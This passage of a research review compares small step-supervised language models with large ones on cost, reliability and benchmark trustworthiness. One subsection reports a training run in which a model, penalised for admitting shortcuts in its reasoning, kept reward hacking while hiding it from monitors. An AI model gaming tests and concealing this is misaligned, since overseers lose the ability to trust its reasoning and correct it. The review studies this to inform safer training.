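total FLOP = 2 × P × S × (T<sub>s</sub> + V × T<sub>v</sub>)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and T<sub>s</sub> and T<sub>v</sub> are their lengths in tokens. With 32 critiques, each twice as long as the solution, a checked solution takes 65 times as much computation as an unchecked one. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, written critiques needed 8 times the computation of majority voting to match it, and 128 times to improve on its best result by 3.8%. The improvement was larger on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%.

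The delay grows more slowly than the computation at first, because a chip can generate several solutions at once. In Montgomery and colleagues' test, one solution took 273 seconds, four took 288 and 16 took 783. Beam search loses part of this advantage because the generator has to wait for scores after every step.

### Long reasoning strains memory

The formula for answering leaves out the cost of looking back at earlier text. A language model keeps a record of every token so far, called the key-value cache, and has to fetch it from memory each time it writes another token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, added this traffic to the bill. Leaving out the user's prompt, their cost for one solution is

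cost = 2 × P × L + (r + I) × D × L²

P is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens written, and D is the size of the cache per token. The constant r accounts for the arithmetic of attending to earlier tokens, and I converts memory traffic into equivalent FLOP. Doubling the length of a solution doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Small models save little on the second term, because the cache grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up another 3.5. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same text is 8 gigabytes. By the parameter formula, a 4B model can generate about 24,000 tokens with the resources a 14B model uses for 8,000. With memory traffic included, it can generate only about 9,000.

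Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on AIME problems. Up to about 14B, using the budget for a larger model improved accuracy more than using it for longer reasoning or more attempts. Above that size, the extra reasoning helped more. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7B. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

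These results count most against small models that reason at length. The compute that grows with the square of solution length is 16 times greater for one solution of 8,000 tokens than for 16 solutions of 500 tokens, so a small model that writes short solutions for a verifier to choose among should be at less of a disadvantage. The same 14B threshold did appear for repeated attempts, but on competition problems, where solutions tend to be long.

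The thresholds are also based on a data center that serves many users at once with each load of the parameters. On a personal computer, loading the parameters can use more resources than any other step, which favors small models. Sparse attention, a software change that fetches only the most relevant parts of the cache, made models of 4B parameters and below competitive again over a wider range of budgets.

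### A comparison in dollars

FLOP leave out a lot of what a user pays for, so Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, charged every call in dollars, including calls to judge or criticize answers. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks in four areas. Five cheap models could answer once or use extra computation in several ways, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 always answered once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the cheap models overall:

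| Tasks | Flash, once | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99.0%, $0.013 | 99.0%, $0.027 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
| App workflows (160) | 48.7%, $0.020 | 51.2%, $0.020 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.363 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

In mathematics, having Flash write three solutions and pick one solved six more problems than having it answer once, at $1.25 per additional problem. Switching from Flash to Opus solved 11 more, at about 28 cents each. DeepSeek charges roughly half as much for Flash outside peak hours, which changes the cost per additional problem to about 60 cents for picking from three solutions and 40 cents for switching to Opus. The six-problem gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number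 of comparisons.

In programming, Flash was cheaper than Opus and at least as good, without any extra computation. Opus would also have scored 99% if the test environment had included a common software library, but it cost about twice as much. On the two kinds of agent task, Opus led by more than 30 points. Extra computation hardly helped Flash there, and having it review its own work every two steps cut its success on app workflows from 48.7% to 34.4%.

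Flash answering once still cost less per success than Opus in every area. For example, each completed workflow cost about 4 cents with Flash and 10 cents with Opus. This saving matters if failures are harmless and easy to spot, but a workflow agent that fails may already have sent the wrong message or deleted a file.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many tokens. GLM-5 costs less than a sixth as much as Opus per output token, but it cost $0.175 per mathematics problem and solved only 65% of the problems. At the listed prices, GLM-5 used about 55,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 5,000 for Opus.

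Judging the answers was often poor value. In programming, when the cheap models judged their own candidates, 376 of the 500 programs they submitted were correct. Running the example tests supplied with each problem gave 453 correct programs from the same candidates and cost 12% to 49% less. In mathematics, judging produced four more correct answers than a three-way vote across 292 sets of solutions, but the vote was 12% to 21% cheaper.

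SELF-POT tests extra computation rather than process supervision, because none of the systems used a trained step verifier. Its prices still limit how much such a verifier could save. At peak rates, three mathematics solutions from Flash cost $0.144 before checking, which is more than one answer from Opus, so even a free and perfect verifier would not make three attempts cheaper. Off-peak, the same solutions cost $0.072, which leaves about 3 cents per problem for checking before the total reaches the price of one Opus answer.

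### Help from larger models

Small models often get their step labels from large ones. For example, a 72B judge labeled steps for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, GPT-4o wrote the critiques that trained the 8B verifier. Even uPRM, which needed no human labels, depended on a general 14B model.

Small models also learn by imitating the reasoning of large ones, as DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 did. Other developers have built on those models. Shim, Kim and colleagues (*When2Think*, 2026) trained the 1.5B version to reason less on easy problems.

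Their measurements show that imitating a large model can also increase the computation needed for every answer. On AIME 2024, the distilled model got at least one of three attempts right on 46.0% of problems, using about 14,200 tokens per answer. An ordinary mathematics model from the same Qwen family scored 22.7% with about 1,060 tokens per answer. On easier word problems, the distilled model wrote more and did worse (79.4% against 84.3%). The new training, which rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for short ones, raised the AIME score to 56.0% and shortened the answers by 28%.

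A third kind of help is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and a larger teacher grades every token. This feedback is even finer than step labels. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the penalty for a token is based on

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is ln(50), or about 3.9. If the teacher gave it 60%, the penalty is slightly negative, which counts as a reward. The teacher's probabilities are used as a proxy for correctness, so a sound step that the teacher would rarely take is penalized.

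On-policy distillation can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning on final answers. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a student model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post on a later paper, puts the savings at 50 to 100 times but describes the token-by-token method as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. The method also needs a teacher model that can already solve the problems, and training that teacher costs money too.

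### Spreading the cost over many answers

The usual reply is that a developer pays for labels or teaching only once. If they cost F dollars and the resulting small model saves s dollars per answer, they pay for themselves after F/s answers. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions, at a cost of about $3,600. If the small model saved a tenth of a cent per answer, it would recover that cost after 3.6 million answers.

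The TinyGSM system also shows that some computation has to be repeated for every question. Its 1.3B generator solved 68.2% of GSM8K problems with one attempt. With a 1.3B verifier choosing among 48 attempts, it reached 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4%. But writing and scoring 48 solutions for each question takes about as much computation as writing one with a 125B model.

Heavy use therefore strengthens the case for using step feedback in training and weakens the case for using it at answering time. When the feedback trains the generator, as Jev's step scores did for the 1.5B agent, the small model's total compute per answer falls as it answers more questions. When a verifier supplies the feedback at answering time, more use makes the small model compare less favorably with a larger one under Snell and colleagues' rule.

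Whether to count the teacher's own training depends on the question. A developer who can rent GPT-4o or download DeepSeek-R1 pays only for the teacher's output. But if the question is whether the field could have skipped building large models, the small model's cost should also include pretraining those large models.

A weaker teacher could reduce the compute needed to produce training solutions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports training a 7B Qwen model on a 1.5B teacher's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. The student's score on MATH rose from 60.2% to 79.0%, compared with the teacher's 59.0%. Training the student with reinforcement learning instead gave 80.2% but took 25 times as long.

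The size of the reasoning teacher mattered less than might be expected. For a 32B student, replacing the 1.5B teacher with a 7B one added 11.4 points on MATH, but moving from 7B to 32B added only 0.4. The 7B student improved more with the 1.5B teacher, which had learned to reason at length, than with a 32B teacher that had not. Even solutions with wrong answers raised the 7B student's score to 70.2%, although correct ones helped much more.

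The students in this experiment were larger than their teachers, so it provides little evidence of how well a small model can replace a large one. The 25-fold saving also seems to leave out the reinforcement learning that the teachers had already gone through. Still, training a 1.5B teacher this way is far cheaper than building a frontier model to teach.

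## Does step supervision make a small model reliable, or only more accurate?

A model that is cheap to run can still be a poor choice if its users have to check everything it writes. Most comparisons of small and large models measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Reliability can also mean reaching those answers by sound reasoning, getting them right on every try, or declining to answer instead of guessing.

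In chess and grade-school arithmetic, checking a small model's steps during training (step supervision) hardly changed how often it got the answer right. But it kept the model's reasoning consistent with its answers, while training on answers alone badly damaged that consistency. There is much less evidence about kinds of reliability other than sound reasoning. Stronger models tend to be more consistent from one try to the next, but few researchers have measured whether small step-supervised models are too.

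### What reliability can mean

The table gives a formula for each of the main measures. In the second row, q is the model's chance of getting a particular question right on a single try.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace error | right answers with a wrong step ÷ all right answers | 8 of 40 right answers: 20% |
| Right on every one of k tries (pass<sup>k</sup>) | q<sup>k</sup>, averaged over the questions | q = 0.9 and k = 5: 59% |
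| Right on every wording | questions answered correctly in all wordings ÷ all questions | 70 of 100 questions: 70% |
| Calibration error | average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 90% confident, 70% right: 20 points |
| Guessing rate | wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals) | 30 wrong, 20 declined: 60% |
| Loss on unfamiliar tasks | accuracy on familiar tasks − accuracy on new ones | 80% and 65%: 15 points |

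Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on the second measure. Suppose both average 80% on 100 questions. Model A has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each independent try. Model B always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right at least once in five tries | 99.97% | 80% |
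| Right on all five tries | 33% | 80% |
| Right in at least three of five tries | 94% | 80% |

Model A's mistakes are scattered, so its users can remove most of them by asking each question five times and taking the most common answer. Voting doesn't help with Model B, but its users can learn which questions not to ask it.

Real models fall in between. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI agents five times on each of 17 engineering-simulation tasks. With a simple agent program, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

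Rewording a question is a similar test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines the reliability gap as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording minus the share it gets right in all of them. A model with a large gap can answer many of the questions, but not reliably when the wording changes.

### Checking every claim in a chess analysis

Chess is a good place to study reasoning because a chess engine can check nearly every claim in an analysis. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained small models to find the best move in a position, which had 27 legal moves on average. They proceeded in three stages:

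1. The model learned to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, which the researchers built from the output of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Each analysis went through three candidate moves. It described any capture, check or forced mate, estimated the player's advantage and chance of winning, and predicted how play would continue.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight analyses of each position. A program picked out the claims by their place in the format and compared them with the engine's stored results.
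3. The model received a reward for the quality of its move, plus a weighted average of the scores for its claims.

For numerical claims, nearly right answers earned partial credit. If a claimed chance of winning was off by d percentage points, its score was

1 − (d − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1)

with full marks for errors below 0.1 points and none for errors above 10. A claim that was off by 5 points therefore scored about 0.5. For captures, the model had to name the right piece and square. Another score depended on whether the model chose the move to which its own analysis gave the highest chance of winning. A missing claim scored zero.

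The weights shifted during training toward the tasks the model still did badly. Recognizing checks was easy, so its weight fell from a seventh to a twentieth within 20 training steps. Predicting the continuation was hardest, so its weight rose to about a quarter.

This table compares three versions of each Qwen3 model. All three were trained to imitate the analyses. Two were then trained further with reinforcement learning, one rewarded for the move alone and the other for both the move and the claims.

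| Model and rewards | Best move found | Move agrees with own analysis | Error in chance of winning | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31 points | 39.9% |
| 8B, moves | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45 points | 21.5% |
| 8B, moves and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 22 points | 61.5% |
| 4B, imitation only | 16.4% | 96.4% | 36 points | 36.9% |
| 4B, moves | 54.6% | 0.0% | 100 points | 7.2% |
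| 4B, moves and claims | 54.4% | 96.8% | 24 points | 61.4% |
| 1.7B, imitation only | 12.8% | 92.9% | 45 points | 3.0% |
| 1.7B, moves | 51.4% | 0.1% | 100 points | 6.7% |
| 1.7B, moves and claims | 52.2% | 97.9% | 25 points | 25.5% |

Rewarding the claims changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size, so the first column shows almost no benefit from step supervision. The other columns show that rewards for moves alone made the models much better at choosing a move but much worse at explaining it. An 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. When only its moves were rewarded, it chose the move its own analysis favored in 31% of positions, compared with 98.5% when its claims were rewarded too.

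The step-checked models had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on the same measures used to judge them. In a separate, more convincing experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the order of the estimated chances of winning partway through an analysis and let the model finish. The step-checked model changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on moves alone. The step-checked model's choice evidently depended on what it had written. This partly answers the worry that step feedback only grades text that has little to do with how a model reaches its answer.

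Engine supervision lengthened each training step only from 610 to 630 seconds, because the engine had analyzed every position beforehand. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning instead, training took about 25% longer and two other language models rated the resulting analyses lower. The trained model had learned to write in a musing, self-questioning style, which GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly scored as careful thought.

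Kim and colleagues got a similar result in arithmetic. Qwen3-0.6B solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems after training on answers alone and 76.3% when a program also checked its steps. The share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the reasoning's conclusion rose from 62.1% to 88.9%. However, these checks are narrower than a trace-error test, and the face-mask solution would pass them.

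### Why small models lost their reasoning sooner

The damage from rewarding moves alone appeared earlier in smaller models. The average error in the chance of winning passed 90 points by training step 200 for the 8B model, step 100 for the 4B model and step 80 for the 1.7B model. (The table's 45 points for the 8B model doesn't fit this timing. It may come from an earlier point in training.)

The 4B and 1.7B models' errors were near 100 points probably because the models had stopped writing estimates, not because they wrote absurd ones. Kim and colleagues counted a missing estimate as 100 points off, and observed that models trained on moves alone often left estimates out or gave almost the same one for every move. The 4B model still looked at several moves and predicted continuations about as well as before. The 1.7B model analyzed barely more than one move per position, which left almost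 nothing to compare.

Kim and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more susceptible to this collapse but don't explain why. A small model may lose less reward by dropping its analysis, because the analysis is less accurate to begin with. After imitation, the 1.7B model's estimates were off by 45 points on average, compared with 31 for the 8B model, and estimates that bad give little help in choosing a move. If this is right, step checks matter most for small models, because rewards for good moves do the least to preserve their reasoning.

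The smallest model also needed the imitation stage. Without it, the 1.7B model never learned to answer in the required format and scored zero throughout, while the 4B and 8B models reached more than 50%.

The step-checked 1.7B model found the best move almost as often as the 8B model trained on moves alone (52.2% against 53.4%), with about a fifth of the parameters, and its choice agreed with its analysis far more often. This gain in consistency cannot be expressed as a multiple of model size, because no model trained on moves alone, at any size tested, recovered the consistency it had after imitation.

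However, a consistent analysis can still be false. Even after training on its claims, the 1.7B model described only a quarter of captures correctly, compared with more than 60% for the 4B and 8B models. Step supervision made the small model follow its own analysis, but getting the facts of the board right required more parameters, up to about 4B.

### Does size bring consistency by itself?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model gets four tries at each variant and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right.

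The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. With four tries at each question, they could solve every family, but under the strict rule they passed only 85.8% of families on average. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97<sup>16</sup>). The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. They are more like Model B than Model A, which means voting over repeated tries would probably fix fewer of their errors than the single-try scores suggest.

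Consistency also separated strong models from weak ones far more clearly than ability did. Each of 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could solve at least 98.5% of the families when it had several tries, but their scores under the strict rule ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found the same pattern in a harder task, diagnosing the causes of system failures. A weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, each tried every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. But Sol solved just 7% or 8% of cases on some tries and not others, compared with about a third for Luna, so the share solved every time was roughly 30 points higher for Sol.

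Neither result isolates the effect of model size, because the companies don't publish parameter counts for these models and the stronger ones have usually had better training as well. A generally strong model can still be inconsistent. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest available, passed 73.7% of the families in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The exam also makes models look worse than ordinary easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models' scores.

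Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text. Supervising the reasoning might not help much either. If a model misreads the picture, every later step can still follow logically, and a verifier that sees only the text can't detect the error.

Scaling may not be able to remove some unreliability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the gap between a model and perfect reliability into two parts. More context can close one part, as when a customer-service model lacks the refund policy it needs. The other part is permanent, because no available context settles whether the output is right. On this account, step supervision would have the same limit, since a verifier can't check a step if no available context settles whether it is right.

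### Guessing instead of declining

A model that can't answer a question should admit it, and leading models differ widely in how often they do. The guessing rate in the first table is what the testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

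GPT-6.2 Astra was thus the most consistent model in Kelly and colleagues' exam, but also the most likely of these four to guess. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed far less but passed only 80.5% of the exam's families. A buyer who wants a reliable model would choose between them based on whether inconsistency or guessing does more harm.

A high guessing rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong 5.9% of the time. One that knows 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time. Small models usually know fewer facts, so they need to be much better at declining to answer to match a large model's error rate.

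Training on answers alone gives a model no reason to decline. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right is worth more than silence. If a wrong answer instead costs c points and declining costs nothing, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 4 it is 80%.

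Step feedback alone doesn't remove the incentive to guess. It can penalize unsupported claims, but the model still needs some reward for declining to answer. A verifier can help by providing a score that the system uses to decide when to decline, though in Uesato and colleagues' experiment an outcome reward model did this about as well as a process reward model.

### Few direct comparisons

The best-known comparisons of small step-supervised models with large ones, including *rStar-Math*, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, measure accuracy. There is little evidence on how consistently the models answer across repeated tries and reworded questions, or on how well calibrated they are.

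VibeThinker-3B's results in programming contests give a rough measure of its reliability over repeated tries. It made four attempts at each of 32 problems and failed 5 of the 128, so it solved between 27 and 30 of the problems on all four attempts. Kimi K2.5 failed 12 attempts, so it solved between 20 and 29 on all four. A 3B model can therefore be very consistent within its specialty, but this isn't evidence for step supervision, because VibeThinker-3B learned mainly from final answers.

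The lack of repeated runs is also a problem for comparisons of accuracy. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs of the same method. A small model that beats a larger one by a few points in a single run may have done so by chance.

In the chess study, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of rewording with two other prompts, one without reminders of how the pieces move and one that allowed any form of reasoning. With free-form reasoning, accuracy fell slightly more for the step-checked model (4.8 percentage points, from 54.2% to 49.4%) than for the model trained on moves alone (4.1 points, from 51.8% to 47.7%), although Kim and colleagues write that it fell less. The step-checked model was more accurate with every prompt, but it was no more stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* covers six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, which is useful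 for studying size, but these are standard releases, so they can't show what step feedback adds.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. The 1.5B household agent did as well in new rooms as in familiar ones, but the 8B medical model fell behind the 32B model it was compared with on questions it hadn't been trained on.

The largest gap in the evidence is calibration. A useful experiment would train small and large models with and without step feedback, record each model's stated confidence, and check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. None of the main comparisons between small step-supervised models and large ones included this test.

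### Checking steps is different from penalizing admissions

Supervising written reasoning risks teaching the model to change what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to get a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

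Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small run that wasn't part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, hacks were discussed about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

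The penalty targeted shortcuts regardless of whether a step was correct, so this was not process supervision in the usual sense. The sentence "I'll return 7, because that is what the test expects" may accurately describe what the model is about to do, in which case a shortcut penalty would apply to it but a correctness check would not mark it down. The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to leave the sentence out.

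The two can overlap in practice. If labellers mark a step as bad because it describes cheating, a verifier trained on their labels will also penalize the model for admitting it. Even a verifier that checks only correctness can reward a model for leaving claims out, if false claims lose points and missing ones don't. Kim and colleagues prevented this by giving missing claims a score of zero, which they could do because they knew in advance which claims a chess analysis should contain. Open-ended tasks have no fixed list of required claims, so a verifier may not detect what the model has left out.

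Google's stated policy, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Instead, it uses what those systems find to repair the training tasks. For example, if a model writes that a test checks only one input, engineers can fix the test without giving the model a reason to hide the next loophole it finds.

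## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

The published comparisons are good evidence that checking and step feedback improve small models, but much weaker evidence about how large a model the improved one can match. Many of the tests are too small to show which model is better, and most of the other faults favor the small model, which is usually the one the researchers worked on.

### Small tests

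If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score's standard error (SE) is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. When two models' scores come from independent tests, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>²). By convention, researchers treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only 5% of the time.

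The table applies these formulas to the guided 3B model that beat a 405B model, using the scores that Liu and colleagues reported.

| Test | Guided 3B (SE) | 405B (SE) | Gap (SE) | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 problems | 30.0% (8.4) | 23.3% (7.7) | 6.7 (11.4) | 0.6 |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 75.6% (1.9) | 71.4% (2.0) | 4.2 (2.8) | 1.5 |

The AIME lead is nine problems to seven, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. The MATH-500 lead is more convincing but still falls short of the threshold. If the 3B model scored 78.2%, the figure given in another table of the same paper, the lead is 2.5 standard errors and exceeds the threshold.

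These formulas can also understate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

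A paired test would be more sensitive, because both models answered the same problems. It ignores the problems that both models solved or both missed. If only the first model solves b problems and only the second solves c, then

gap = (b − c) / n

SE of gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On MATH-500, the 3B model solved 21 more problems than the 405B model. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 195 problems, with one model right and the other wrong, and the standard error would be 2.8 points, as before. If they disagreed on only 61, with the 3B model right on 41 and the 405B model right on 20, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points and the lead would be 2.7 standard errors. The lead would pass the threshold if they disagreed on fewer than about 115 problems. Liu and colleagues' table gives only the totals, so readers can't run this test.

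Comparing the models problem by problem can't show that the AIME result is more than chance. At best, the 3B model solved two problems that the 405B model missed and missed none that the 405B model solved. If the models were equally good, two problems that only one of them solved would both favor the same model half the time.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when each model answers every question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to that of a single score. By this rule, the 3B model's lead on MATH-500 would be slightly more than two standard errors, but the rule is based on ordinary answers, not guided search.

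Wang also found that most of the error in a paired test usually comes from models answering the same question differently on different tries. Asking each question several times therefore helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest true gap that a test will detect 80% of the time:

smallest gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K) / n)

K is the number of answers to each question. For each model, σ² is the average variance among its answers to the same question, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Miller's illustrative values, 1/6 for each σ² and 1/9 for ω², give these results:

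| Questions | One answer each | Ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in the AIME | 34 points | 19 points |
| 500, as in MATH-500 | 8.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 3.4 points |

When models solve some of a test's problems and miss others, chance affects which ones they solve, so the usual statistics apply even if the test is small and its problems are very hard. One defense of small tests is that nobody solves a very hard problem by luck, and Wang agrees that a single solution to an important open problem would be convincing.

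In any one test, chance is as likely to help the large model as the small one. But selective reporting probably inflates the published leads on average, as it does the published multipliers.

### Scores that depend on the settings

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine open models with 1.5B or 7B parameters under different test setups. The table shows how much a model's score could change as a result.

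| What they varied | Largest reported change |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 runs | 15 points |
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words | 15 points |
| Top-p, a cutoff that excludes unlikely words | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Instruction-tuned models also did worse without the chat template, the standard wrapper that marks a question as coming from a user. A low limit on output length cut off some solutions before they reached an answer.

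Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. They did this for a set of published models that all started from the 1.5B model DeepSeek distilled from R1. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
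| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The retest found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite published gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. Of all the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Imitating larger models' solutions gave more dependable gains. OpenThinker, a 7B model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size.

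Most of these models learned from final answers or from imitation, so the retest is mainly a warning about methods. Liu and colleagues describe one exception, Eurus-2, as trained with implicit process rewards. It beat the same instruction-tuned model by 3 points on MATH-500 and by almost 7 on AIME 2025. However, it had also learned from written solutions, so the gains may not come from the process rewards.

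Testing practice was still uneven in 2026. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) averages eight runs of every test, with standard deviations below 5 points on the AIME and below half a point on most larger tests. *PEAR* (2026) uses 16 answers to each AIME problem but only one to each MATH-500 problem. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 20% on AIME 2024 for the distilled 1.5B model, almost nine points below the average in Hochlehnert and colleagues' earlier retest. Best-of-N raises the 20% score to 30%, but that is only about one point above the model's unaided average in the retest.

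The rule for grading answers can matter just as much. *DiffCoT* (2026) grades Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 by several rules, including "strict" and the more lenient "contain". The paper's training method raised the strict score from 5.5% to 30.0%, but the lenient score only from 23.3% to 35.5%. About half of the strict gain may therefore come from learning to format answers as expected. Step-DPO, an earlier method that trains on preferences between individual steps, gained about five points under either rule.

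Researchers tend to tune their own system more carefully than the systems they compare it with, so this fault usually favors the small model. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 0 for single answers and 0.7 for guided ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally raised peak accuracy, but they tested small reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the lower temperature hurt the 405B model. Scores for the larger models also differ between papers. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 56.7% on AIME 2024 in the *rStar-Math* comparison but 63.6% in Liu and colleagues' table.

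### Test problems in the training data

A model may do well on a published test because it saw the problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
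|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after the model's release, it did so for 2%. This difference is hard to explain unless the older problems were in its training data.

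Memorization can also make a training method look effective when it isn't. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. The same training barely changed a Llama model's score or lowered it. Much of the Qwen model's apparent gain only restored the score it already had without a chat template.

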